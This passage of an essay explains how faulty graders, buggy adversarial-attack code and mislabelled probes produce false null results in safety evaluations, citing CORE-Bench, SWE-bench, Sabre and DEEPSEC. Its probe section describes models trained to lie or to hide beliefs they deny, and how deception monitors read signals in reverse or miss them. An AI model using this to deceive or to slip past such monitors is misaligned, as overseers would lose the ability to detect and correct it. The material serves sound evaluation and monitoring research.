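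| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| With Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| With Claude Code, after corrections | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The first increase, of 16 tasks, came from the scaffold, so it is a case of weak elicitation rather than a grading problem. The effect varied between models. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

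The second increase came from correcting the benchmark. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer worked. Eight more passes would have raised the total from 35 to 43, but the agent passed only 42 of the remaining 44 tasks, so one of the nine affected tasks must already have counted as a pass. Only two of the ten failures recorded for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code were the agent's own.

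The grader had marked 34 or 35 of the 42 real successes as correct, so its sensitivity in the formula was a little over 0.8 and it was mostly working. The team did not publish a regraded score for the earlier CORE-Agent run, so some of its 26 failures may also have been correct answers, and the scaffold's true effect may differ from 16 tasks.

Most of the lost answers resulted from a reasonable precaution. Results can vary slightly from run to run, so the team used its three manual runs to calculate a 95% prediction interval and accepted any answer inside it. The interval is the mean of the runs plus or minus

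*t* × *sd* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *sd* is the standard deviation of the runs, *n* is their number and *t* is about 4.3 for three runs. If the runs give 0.909, 0.912 and 0.915, the standard deviation is 0.003 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.897 to 0.927. If all three give exactly 0.912, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that reports 0.9120000001, because its computer rounds differently, then fails. The grader was strictest on the most reproducible results.

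Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later searched the transcripts more thoroughly and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

| Error in CORE-Bench Hard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected valid answers | 7 |
| The task was unsolvable | 4 |
| The question was unclear or wrong | 3 |
| The reference answer was wrong | 1 |

Some of the valid answers differed from the reference only in rounding. One paper's output included an unrounded accuracy in a text file and a rounded one in a figure, and the grader accepted only the rounded one. Another task asked for a p-value, but three in the output fitted the question. The wrong reference answer gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest.

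One error remained after the manual runs. The team had run the paper's code three times to establish the correct answer, and got the same result each time. When several agents later gave other answers without any visible mistake, the team ran the code twice more and found that its result varied.

The corrections seem to have worked. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from nine combinations of model and scaffold on the revised benchmark, and only three involved rounding or a mismatched format. The scaffold still mattered, since GPT-5.4 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI.

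### Why weak agents did not expose these errors

When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%. They failed most often because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software a paper needed. An agent that never gets the code to run gives no answer for the grader to reject, and never discovers that a dataset has disappeared. Opus 4.5 reached the end of most tasks, often using a correct method that the team had not anticipated.

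Such errors are also hard to find when scores are low. Suppose the grader misses one success in six. If an agent solves 9 of 45 tasks, the grader wrongly fails one or two of them, and these are mixed in with 36 real failures. Somebody who reads ten failed transcripts at random would probably find no grading error. If an agent solves 42 tasks, the grader wrongly fails seven and there are only three real failures, so seven of the ten failed transcripts contain a correct answer.

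Grading errors are likely to stay hidden in the evaluations that report the lowest risk, because if no model has ever succeeded at a task, nobody has seen whether the grader recognises a success. A developer may also see a score level off and conclude that models have reached a limit, when the remaining tasks just have faulty tests. Kapoor advises checking the last unsolved tasks by hand. That is too late for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the grader has to work for the first model that succeeds.

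### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject working code

The same problem affected a benchmark that OpenAI used for safety decisions. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks it to fix the code. The grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix, along with older tests to check that nothing else broke. The model cannot see the tests and must pass all of them.

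OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, which in 2024 included a Medium risk level for models that could act autonomously. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the benchmark was "systematically underestimating" this ability. In one task, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the function issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model could not read.

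OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's score with the best scaffold rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of this increase could have come from selecting easier tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

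The screening was strict, yet it missed a lot. By early 2026 the best scores had slowed to around 80%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions:

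| Fault in the 138 audited problems | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests required details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features the description did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. A model can solve the problem completely and still fail, because the tests crash before they reach its solution. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

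The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It corresponds to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the apparent limit of the models' ability was close to the highest score the test allowed.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or task descriptions from memory, because the projects are public and were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced this setting in a later version.

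There's no reason to expect the increase in a score from memorised answers to cancel out the decrease from overly strict tests. In a dangerous-capability evaluation with private tasks, the model has no answers to remember, so nothing offsets the decrease.

A test can also fail because of the computer it runs on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and gives results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure.

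### SWE-bench Pro and the opposite error

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of them broken (34.1%).

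This 30% includes tests that are too strict and descriptions that leave out requirements, but also tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, so it doesn't estimate how often the grader rejects correct work. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents for 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it.

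An independent audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found both errors months earlier, with Claude doing much of the analysis. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests were copied from a project when its code for "is not one of" wrongly did the same as "is one of", so they required the wrong result and would fail a correct solution. Models could also pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the fixes from the projects' histories.

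CORE-Bench also had both flaws that could lower scores and flaws that could raise them. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without reproducing the paper. Four of these were also among the 15 tasks with errors. In one of the 20, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot and could guess it from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Correcting only the errors that lower scores would have left the benchmark too lenient.

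Fixing an overly strict grader can introduce this problem. The second version of the grading function at the start of this section skips any symbols before the number and stops reading at a decimal point, so it would pass both "ANSWER: -1204" and "ANSWER: 1204.7". Anyone who loosens a pattern should test it on wrong answers as well as right ones.

The simplest case is a grader that accepts an empty answer. According to Kapoor, TauBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking to a user, counted empty responses as successes. This can happen when a grader checks only that the agent did nothing wrong, since an agent that does nothing will pass. The error overstates a model's ability in a capability test and hides risk in a test of harmful behaviour, where passing means that the model did no harm. For example, if the harness loses every reply, such a grader will mark them all as safe.

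## Can the attack code find a weakness that is there?

Some safety experiments test a defence by attacking it, and if the attacks fail, the researchers report that the defence works. A bug in the attack code can therefore produce a false null, just as a grader that misses correct answers can. The best-documented cases concern defences for image classifiers, because researchers in that field often publish their code and try to break each other's work. Much of the evidence comes from one critic, Nicholas Carlini, who also noticed the grading errors in CORE-Bench. By his own count, he has broken over 30 published defences.

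### How an attack measures robustness

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, it is usually a picture with changes too small to alter what a person would see in it. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker can change every pixel by up to a limit called ε, which researchers typically set to 0.3. A 7 with such changes still looks like a 7 to a person, but a simple classifier may label it 0.

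Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within this limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Random changes are a poor substitute for an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases.

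Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original image and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is. FGSM makes every pixel brighter or darker by the full ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the image within the limit.

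An attack has a sensitivity, like a grader. Suppose *r* is the true robust accuracy, so that a share 1 − *r* of the images have a weakness, and the attack finds a share *s* of those weaknesses. The experiment then reports a robust accuracy of

1 − *s* · (1 − *r*)

If a defence gives no protection and the attack finds 5% of the weaknesses, the reported robustness is 95%. As long as the experimenter has built the defence correctly and the attack stays within the limit on changes to the image, mistakes in the attack can only make the defence look better. A false success is easy to catch, because anyone can check it by running the classifier on the altered image.

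### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without removing any weakness, by making the gradient useless. This is gradient masking. In the following constructed example, the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier, and the experimenter tests it with FGSM:

```python
def defended(x):
    return model(torch.round(x * 10) / 10)

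def fgsm(x, label, eps):
    x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    F.cross_entropy(defended(x), label).backward()
    return (x + eps * x.grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
```

A very small change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so the function returns the original image. The program finishes normally and reports the same accuracy with the attack as without it. The defence looks perfect because it was tested only on the original images.

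The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The code still rounds the pixels when it calculates the classifier's answer, but it replaces the rounding with a smooth function when it calculates the gradient. Often this function simply leaves the image unchanged. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a pixel by at most 0.05, so the substitute gradient is usually close enough to be useful.

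But it is still the wrong gradient and can be much worse than the right one. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) warned in a footnote to *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that attacks often perform worse with BPDA than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully. The evaluation of Sabre had this fault four years later.

### Sabre

Sabre transforms each image, partly to remove noise, before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. The paper claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, from 29% to 11%.

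In Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the cause of this apparent robustness is a single line in the evaluation code. Slightly simplified, the original line and Carlini's replacement are:

```python
self.transform = BPDAWrapper(model.transform)   # original
self.transform = model.transform                # replacement
```

The transformation already had a useful gradient. The wrapper replaced it with a poor substitute, so the attack searched in the wrong directions. With the wrapper removed, the same attack reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. BPDA affects only the gradient, so the classifier gave the same answers with and without the wrapper, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the bug.

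Carlini describes what happened next in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). When he reported the bug, the authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version with an extra component, missing from the paper, that rounded pixel values. This time the evaluation needed a BPDA wrapper around the rounding and didn't have one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time, though on MNIST the attack succeeded on only 21% of images.

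The authors defended the omission by saying that the new component was not fundamental to their method and that conference papers have limited space. Carlini answered that if Sabre is insecure without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component is unnecessary, the original break still holds. The authors also told him that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He asked for details six times in six weeks and then approached the conference's program chairs, without success.

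After he published his findings in May 2024, the authors sent him new code with a patch of about 300 lines. He broke that version by disabling one line during the attack. They revised the defence a third time, and he broke that version with a similarly small change.

Carlini is the source for all these replies, and he was a party to the dispute. But his changes to the code are public and short enough for anyone to test. If the first release was incomplete, the published figures may have come from code that no outsider had examined. The revisions were also partly new defences, so a good result for one would not have confirmed the paper's figures.

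### Results that a working attack cannot produce

Reviewers could have found a fault in Sabre's evaluation without running any code, because a correctly working attack could not have produced some of the published results, however good the defence was.

The clearest sign was the accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square. A classifier can then only guess which of the ten digits the image showed, and it will be right about 10% of the time. The Sabre paper reported much higher accuracy. Carlini gives the figure as 92.66%, which GPT-4 estimated from a screenshot of a graph and he says he checked. In his blog post, he says only "over 60%".

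Both readings lead to the same conclusion, but they differ in how bad the attack must have been. If true robust accuracy was at most 10%, a reported 92.66% means the attack found at most about 8% of the weaknesses. A reported 60% would mean it found at most about 44%.

In one set of results, Sabre also appeared more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). This can't happen if the attack works, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The authors explained that their defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini replied that, in that case, returning the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

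Another sign was that many-step attacks did worse than one-step attacks. A many-step attack can correct its course, and with suitable settings it could copy the one-step attack and stop. If extra steps make it weaker, then probably either the gradient is leading it away from the weakness or somebody chose the settings badly. Either way, the experiment hasn't measured what a competent attacker could do.

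A paper that the same conference accepted in 2023 reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time, even when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any picture with any other.

These checks all rely on the fact that more options cannot weaken an attacker's best possible attack. More information shouldn't weaken it either, so an attacker who can inspect the defence should do at least as well as one who prepares the images on an undefended model and then uses them on the defended one.

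Dhillon and Carlini used this comparison to investigate stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack that used the defence's own gradients succeeded less than 50% of the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Images prepared on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time. They concluded that the defence was masking its gradients, so they took gradients from the undefended network and checked each image against the defended one. This attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.1%.

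They were correcting an earlier mistake by Carlini that had made the defence look worse than it was. In a 2018 paper, he and two colleagues had reported breaking the defence, but his copy left out a step that averages the network's output over many runs. To reach the published accuracy on normal images, he had to set one parameter to twice the value the defence's designers recommended, which should have alerted him to the error. The original attack did not work on a correct copy, so although the defence was weak, the 2018 experiment hadn't shown it.

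### DEEPSEC

The researchers who built Sabre had attacked their own defence badly. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform, was meant to make such mistakes less likely by giving researchers one set of attacks and defences to compare. Its developers had reimplemented many of these from scratch. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, checked four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

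Even FGSM, which takes a single step, was wrong. DEEPSEC reported that it fooled an undefended MNIST classifier on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same classifier on 66%. The other three attacks also did worse than they should have:

| Attack on an undefended MNIST classifier | Success reported by DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's version, same classifier) |
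| JSMA | 76% | 95% (official version) |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% (earlier research) |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% (earlier research) |

JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and BIM is a many-step version of FGSM. These low numbers were a warning because the classifier had no defence, and an attack that often fails on a system known to be weak can't show whether another system is robust.

An unfinished draft of the critique describes how Carlini found the FGSM fault. He copied DEEPSEC's trained classifier into CleverHans, an established library of attacks, and confirmed that the original and the copy gave the same answer with the same confidence for every image. He then ran the CleverHans version of FGSM on the copy, saved the altered images and gave them to the original classifier. The images fooled the original as often as the copy, which ruled out a mistake in the copying and left DEEPSEC's attack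 code as the cause. Anyone who has an AI agent rewrite a standard attack can make the same comparison.

DEEPSEC's verdicts on defences would have been unreliable even with a correct version of FGSM, because the platform never attacked the defences directly. It generated adversarial images using an undefended model, then tested each defended model on those same images. Carlini's draft compares this to testing a computer that stores its data in an unusual order against existing malware, which would fail only because nobody had adapted it to that computer.

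DEEPSEC also averaged the results of several attacks. A real attacker would choose the attack that works best, so adding weak or broken attacks to the average makes a defence look stronger.

Another problem was that DEEPSEC tested each defence only with altered images that had already fooled the undefended model. Against one defence, an attack called LLC had a success rate of 39%, and ILLC, its many-step version, had 16.3%. But LLC had fooled the undefended model on only 134 of 1,000 images, so its 39% amounts to about 52 images. ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000, so its 16.3% amounts to 163. ILLC therefore fooled the defended model on about three times as many images as LLC, even though its success rate was less than half as high.

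DEEPSEC's tables also showed an attacker allowed to change MNIST pixels by up to 0.6 succeeding less often than one limited to 0.2. This should be impossible, because a competent attacker with the higher limit could still take a smaller step. Carlini's draft attributes the result to FGSM, which always takes one step of the full permitted size and can overshoot.

### Six faults and how to detect them

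*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Carlini, 2021) draws on experience of this kind to list six faults, each with an automated check.

| Fault | Sign that it is present |
|---|---|
| The gradient is unavailable | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average |
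| The code discards a success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image does not |
| The attack stops too early | The best loss so far is still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the defence | The image fools the copy but not the real defence |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes |

The check for an unavailable gradient would catch the rounding example above. It might not catch Sabre's original bug, since a poor substitute gradient need not be zero. To detect a poor substitute, an experimenter can move the image slightly in some direction and compare the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. A large mismatch indicates a bug unless the code uses BPDA on purpose.

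Attack code can have a silent bug that discards successful attacks. Suppose PGD takes 100 steps and fools the classifier at step 40, but later steps change the image so that the classifier gets it right again. Many programs kept only the image from step 100, so they would have recorded a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. In the evaluation of one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, it affected 23% of the images.

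CleverHans was one of the four libraries. The bug can't have affected Carlini's FGSM comparison, because a one-step attack has no earlier success to discard. But an attack can agree with an established library and still be wrong, since both may contain the same error. A simple fix is for the program to keep the best image found at any step.

To test their checks, Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and repaired the faults that the checks identified. Robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% in the original evaluations and from 0% to 9% after the repairs. It fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, a training method that made gradients numerically unstable. Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 reduced it from 48% to 0% for a defence that combined several varied models.

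The researchers chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, so the results show that the checks can find such faults but not how common the faults are. The checks don't flag every evaluation. They raised no warning on two that the researchers considered sound, one of an undefended model with 0% robust accuracy and one of a model trained on adversarial examples with 48%.

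Using a stronger ready-made attack was less reliable. One version of AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, left a defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength with 3% robust accuracy. Another version, which differed only in its loss function, left it with 68%. On defensive distillation the order was reversed. The first version left 99% robust accuracy and the second left 0%, so a researcher who had run only the first could have reported a nearly perfect defence.

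Pintor and colleagues also examined six more recent defences and found signs of a stuck search in all of them. They reasonably called these evaluations unreliable, but for some defences the signs appeared on as few as two of the ten images they checked. These results show that the attack sometimes gets stuck, but not how much lower the true robust accuracy is than the reported figure.

An evaluation can pass all six checks and still miss a weakness that a different attack might find. The best way to look for such a weakness is to design an attack around the particular defence, but this is difficult to automate and easy to do badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried to attack them in this way. In 2025, stronger testing also broke many language model defences with reported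 attack success rates near zero.

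## Was the probe trained and tested on the right labels?

A probe reads a model's activations directly, but it can only detect what its labels describe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the fact that it is deceiving someone. They run the model on 400 prompts and save the activations at one layer and one token. They label each example honest or deceptive and train a linear classifier on half of them. The classifier gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The researchers then use the classifier to score the other half.

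The usual measure of a probe is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. If three deceptive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the deceptive example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 on average.

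A probe score near 0.5 does not show that the model fails to represent a concept, though researchers often read it that way. Even with perfect labels, it shows only that the probe found no linear pattern at one layer and one token. With wrong labels, the score may not be evidence about what the model represents.

### What each fault does to the AUC

This constructed code gives activations the wrong labels:

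```python
acts = [activation(model, ex.text, layer=20) for ex in examples]
random.shuffle(examples)
labels = [ex.deceptive for ex in examples]
```

The second line shuffles the examples after the first has saved their activations. Each activation then gets another example's label, so the AUC is about 0.5 whatever the model represents. Pairing each activation with its label before shuffling prevents this.

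Researchers do not appear to have traced any published null result in AI safety to wrong probe labels. The closest documented case comes from the search for anomalous graphs, such as unusual molecules. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports that a benchmark's released code compared each detector's scores with labels from a second, differently shuffled pass through the data. The average AUC over 13 datasets was 0.498. With the correct labels, the same scores gave AUCs from 0.309 to 0.748 across the datasets.

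The shuffled labels were wrong for only 19% to 51% of the examples. If 10% of the examples in a dataset are deceptive, shuffling all the labels leaves about 82% of them unchanged, so checking a few may not reveal the fault.

Other faults have different effects. In this table, *A* is the AUC the probe would have with correct labels throughout.

| Fault | Only the test labels are wrong | Training and test labels are wrong |
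|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Labels off by one, examples in random order | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Labels off by one, classes alternate | 1 − *A* | *A*, but the probe is reversed |
| Classes flipped | 1 − *A* | *A*, but the probe is reversed |
| Labels describe the instruction | Depends on how often the model obeyed | Often high |

If a file lists the honest version of each prompt followed by the deceptive version, shifting the labels by one place flips every label. The same mistake affects only one or two labels when the file has 200 honest examples followed by 200 deceptive ones.

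An AUC of 0.05 exposes reversed labels, because a probe that had learned nothing would have an AUC of about 0.5. A reversed probe with an AUC of 0.95 is more dangerous. It passes every test on data with the same labelling error, but as a monitor it would give deceptive replies its lowest scores and fail to flag them.

Summary figures such as the highest accuracy can also hide a signal that the probe reads in reverse. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a study of removing traces of memorised text from a model, reports a case where the highest probe accuracy across five depths was 0.650. Accuracy at the deepest was 0.189, which becomes 0.811 if the probe's answers are reversed, so the strongest signal was at the depth with the lowest accuracy.

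Reversing every low score would also be a mistake. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers. Both were within the range that 2,000 random directions produced, so they were not good evidence of a reversed signal.

### How random label errors shrink the AUC

Suppose half of the test examples are deceptive, and each label is wrong with probability *r*, regardless of the probe's score. To measure the AUC, the code picks one example labelled deceptive and one labelled honest. There are three possibilities:

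| Labels in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the one labelled deceptive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − *r*)² | *A* |
| Both wrong | *r*² | 1 − *A* |
| One wrong | 2*r*(1 − *r*) | 0.5 |

If one label is wrong, both examples belong to the same class and either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

measured AUC = (1 − *r*)²*A* + *r*²(1 − *A*) + *r*(1 − *r*)

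which simplifies to

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*r*)(*A* − 0.5)

For a very good probe with a true AUC of 0.95:

| Share of wrong labels *r* | Calculation | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 × 0.45 | 0.50 |

The middle row's AUC of 0.59 could easily be mistaken for a null result. With 50 test examples in each class, a probe that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of experiments.

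*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends this result to errors that are more common in one class. The factor 1 − 2*r* becomes the share of examples labelled deceptive that are truly deceptive, minus the share of examples labelled honest that are truly deceptive. Suppose a team labels examples by the instruction it gave, and the model lies 80% of the time when told to and never otherwise. The factor is then 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so a true AUC of 0.95 again shrinks to 0.86.

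Random errors in the training labels can do less damage. The same work proves that, for certain loss functions, the best possible classifier is the same with or without these errors. Ordinary logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, doesn't use one of these loss functions, and noisy labels still require more data. But a team with time to check only some of its labels should probably start with the test set.

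The formula doesn't apply when the errors follow a pattern the probe can learn. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) discloses that its labels mark some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grader couldn't parse. The paper uses the same labelling method to train and test its probes. Such a probe might do well partly by recognising badly formatted answers, and the AUC would not show this.

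### Correct labels for the wrong property

A label can be accurate and still describe something other than what the researchers want to detect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) scored probes on three models against two sets of labels. The AUC was at least 0.985 when the labels recorded whether the researchers had inserted an error into the model's reasoning, but only 0.49 to 0.53, about chance, when they recorded whether that error made the model fail a problem it could otherwise solve. Someone with only the second set might have concluded that the probes had found nothing.

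*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can produce a false null result about deception. In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. He then trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with the ally.

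On conversations with the rival, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The labels had no errors. With an ally, the true bit and the model's prescribed answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe learns. With a rival, they are opposites, so the AUC of 0.006 for the true bit is an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

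Jayabahu cautions that the second probe had about twice as many training examples and that, because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model it has never caught lying.

His results also show that a probe's performance can depend heavily on where it reads. In a version where the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, a probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. A team that looked only at layer 10 would have reported a null. Reading the wrong token can also produce a null. Chat formats put headers of different lengths before the model's reply, so code that reads the third token from the end gets a different kind of token in Llama than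 in Gemma.

Testing the probe on more data of the same kind may not reveal a problem. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared a newly trained probe with one trained on another version. Both were perfect on new conversations with the ally, but with the rival, the newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the other had 0.986.

### How deception studies check their labels

To label a reply as a lie, researchers need to know that the model believes something else. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took unusual care to check this in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. When a prompt told the model to lie, they used trivia questions and kept only those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They also trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They discarded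 attempts in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

They then checked whether the belief affected other tasks. One test asked for a French translation in which the verb form depends on the user's gender. In 78% of answers to such questions, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as if they held the belief. The other 22% are not necessarily failures, because a model doesn't have to use the belief in every answer.

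Two probes did much worse on the trained liars than on prompted lies. The Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is trained on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other, Did-You-Lie, uses the model's activations when it answers a question about whether it has just lied. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies.

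| Median result | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Apollo, AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie, balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Did-You-Lie, AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe tended to score lies above honest replies, with an AUC of 0.75, even though its balanced accuracy of 0.52 was close to chance. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the probe flags a reply. The researchers set this threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies, and it did not suit the trained models.

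Label errors alone probably don't explain the fall in AUC. By the formula above, about 20% of the labels would have to be randomly wrong to lower the AUC from 0.91 to 0.75, which seems unlikely after such strict filtering. Apollo also had a low AUC, 0.68, on an untrained model prompted to conceal the user's gender. Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.90 on that model, which suggests that the training caused Did-You-Lie's decline.

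Cooney and colleagues also found problems in earlier work. In one dataset of supposed lies, a model that checked the reference answers disagreed with 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lie labels. If every disagreement were a labeling error unrelated to the probe's score, an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.74. This is a worst case because the checking model also makes mistakes.

They also found that the code for the original Apollo study appeared to set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens when it should have used each reply's average score. Correcting this reduced the share of lies detected on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

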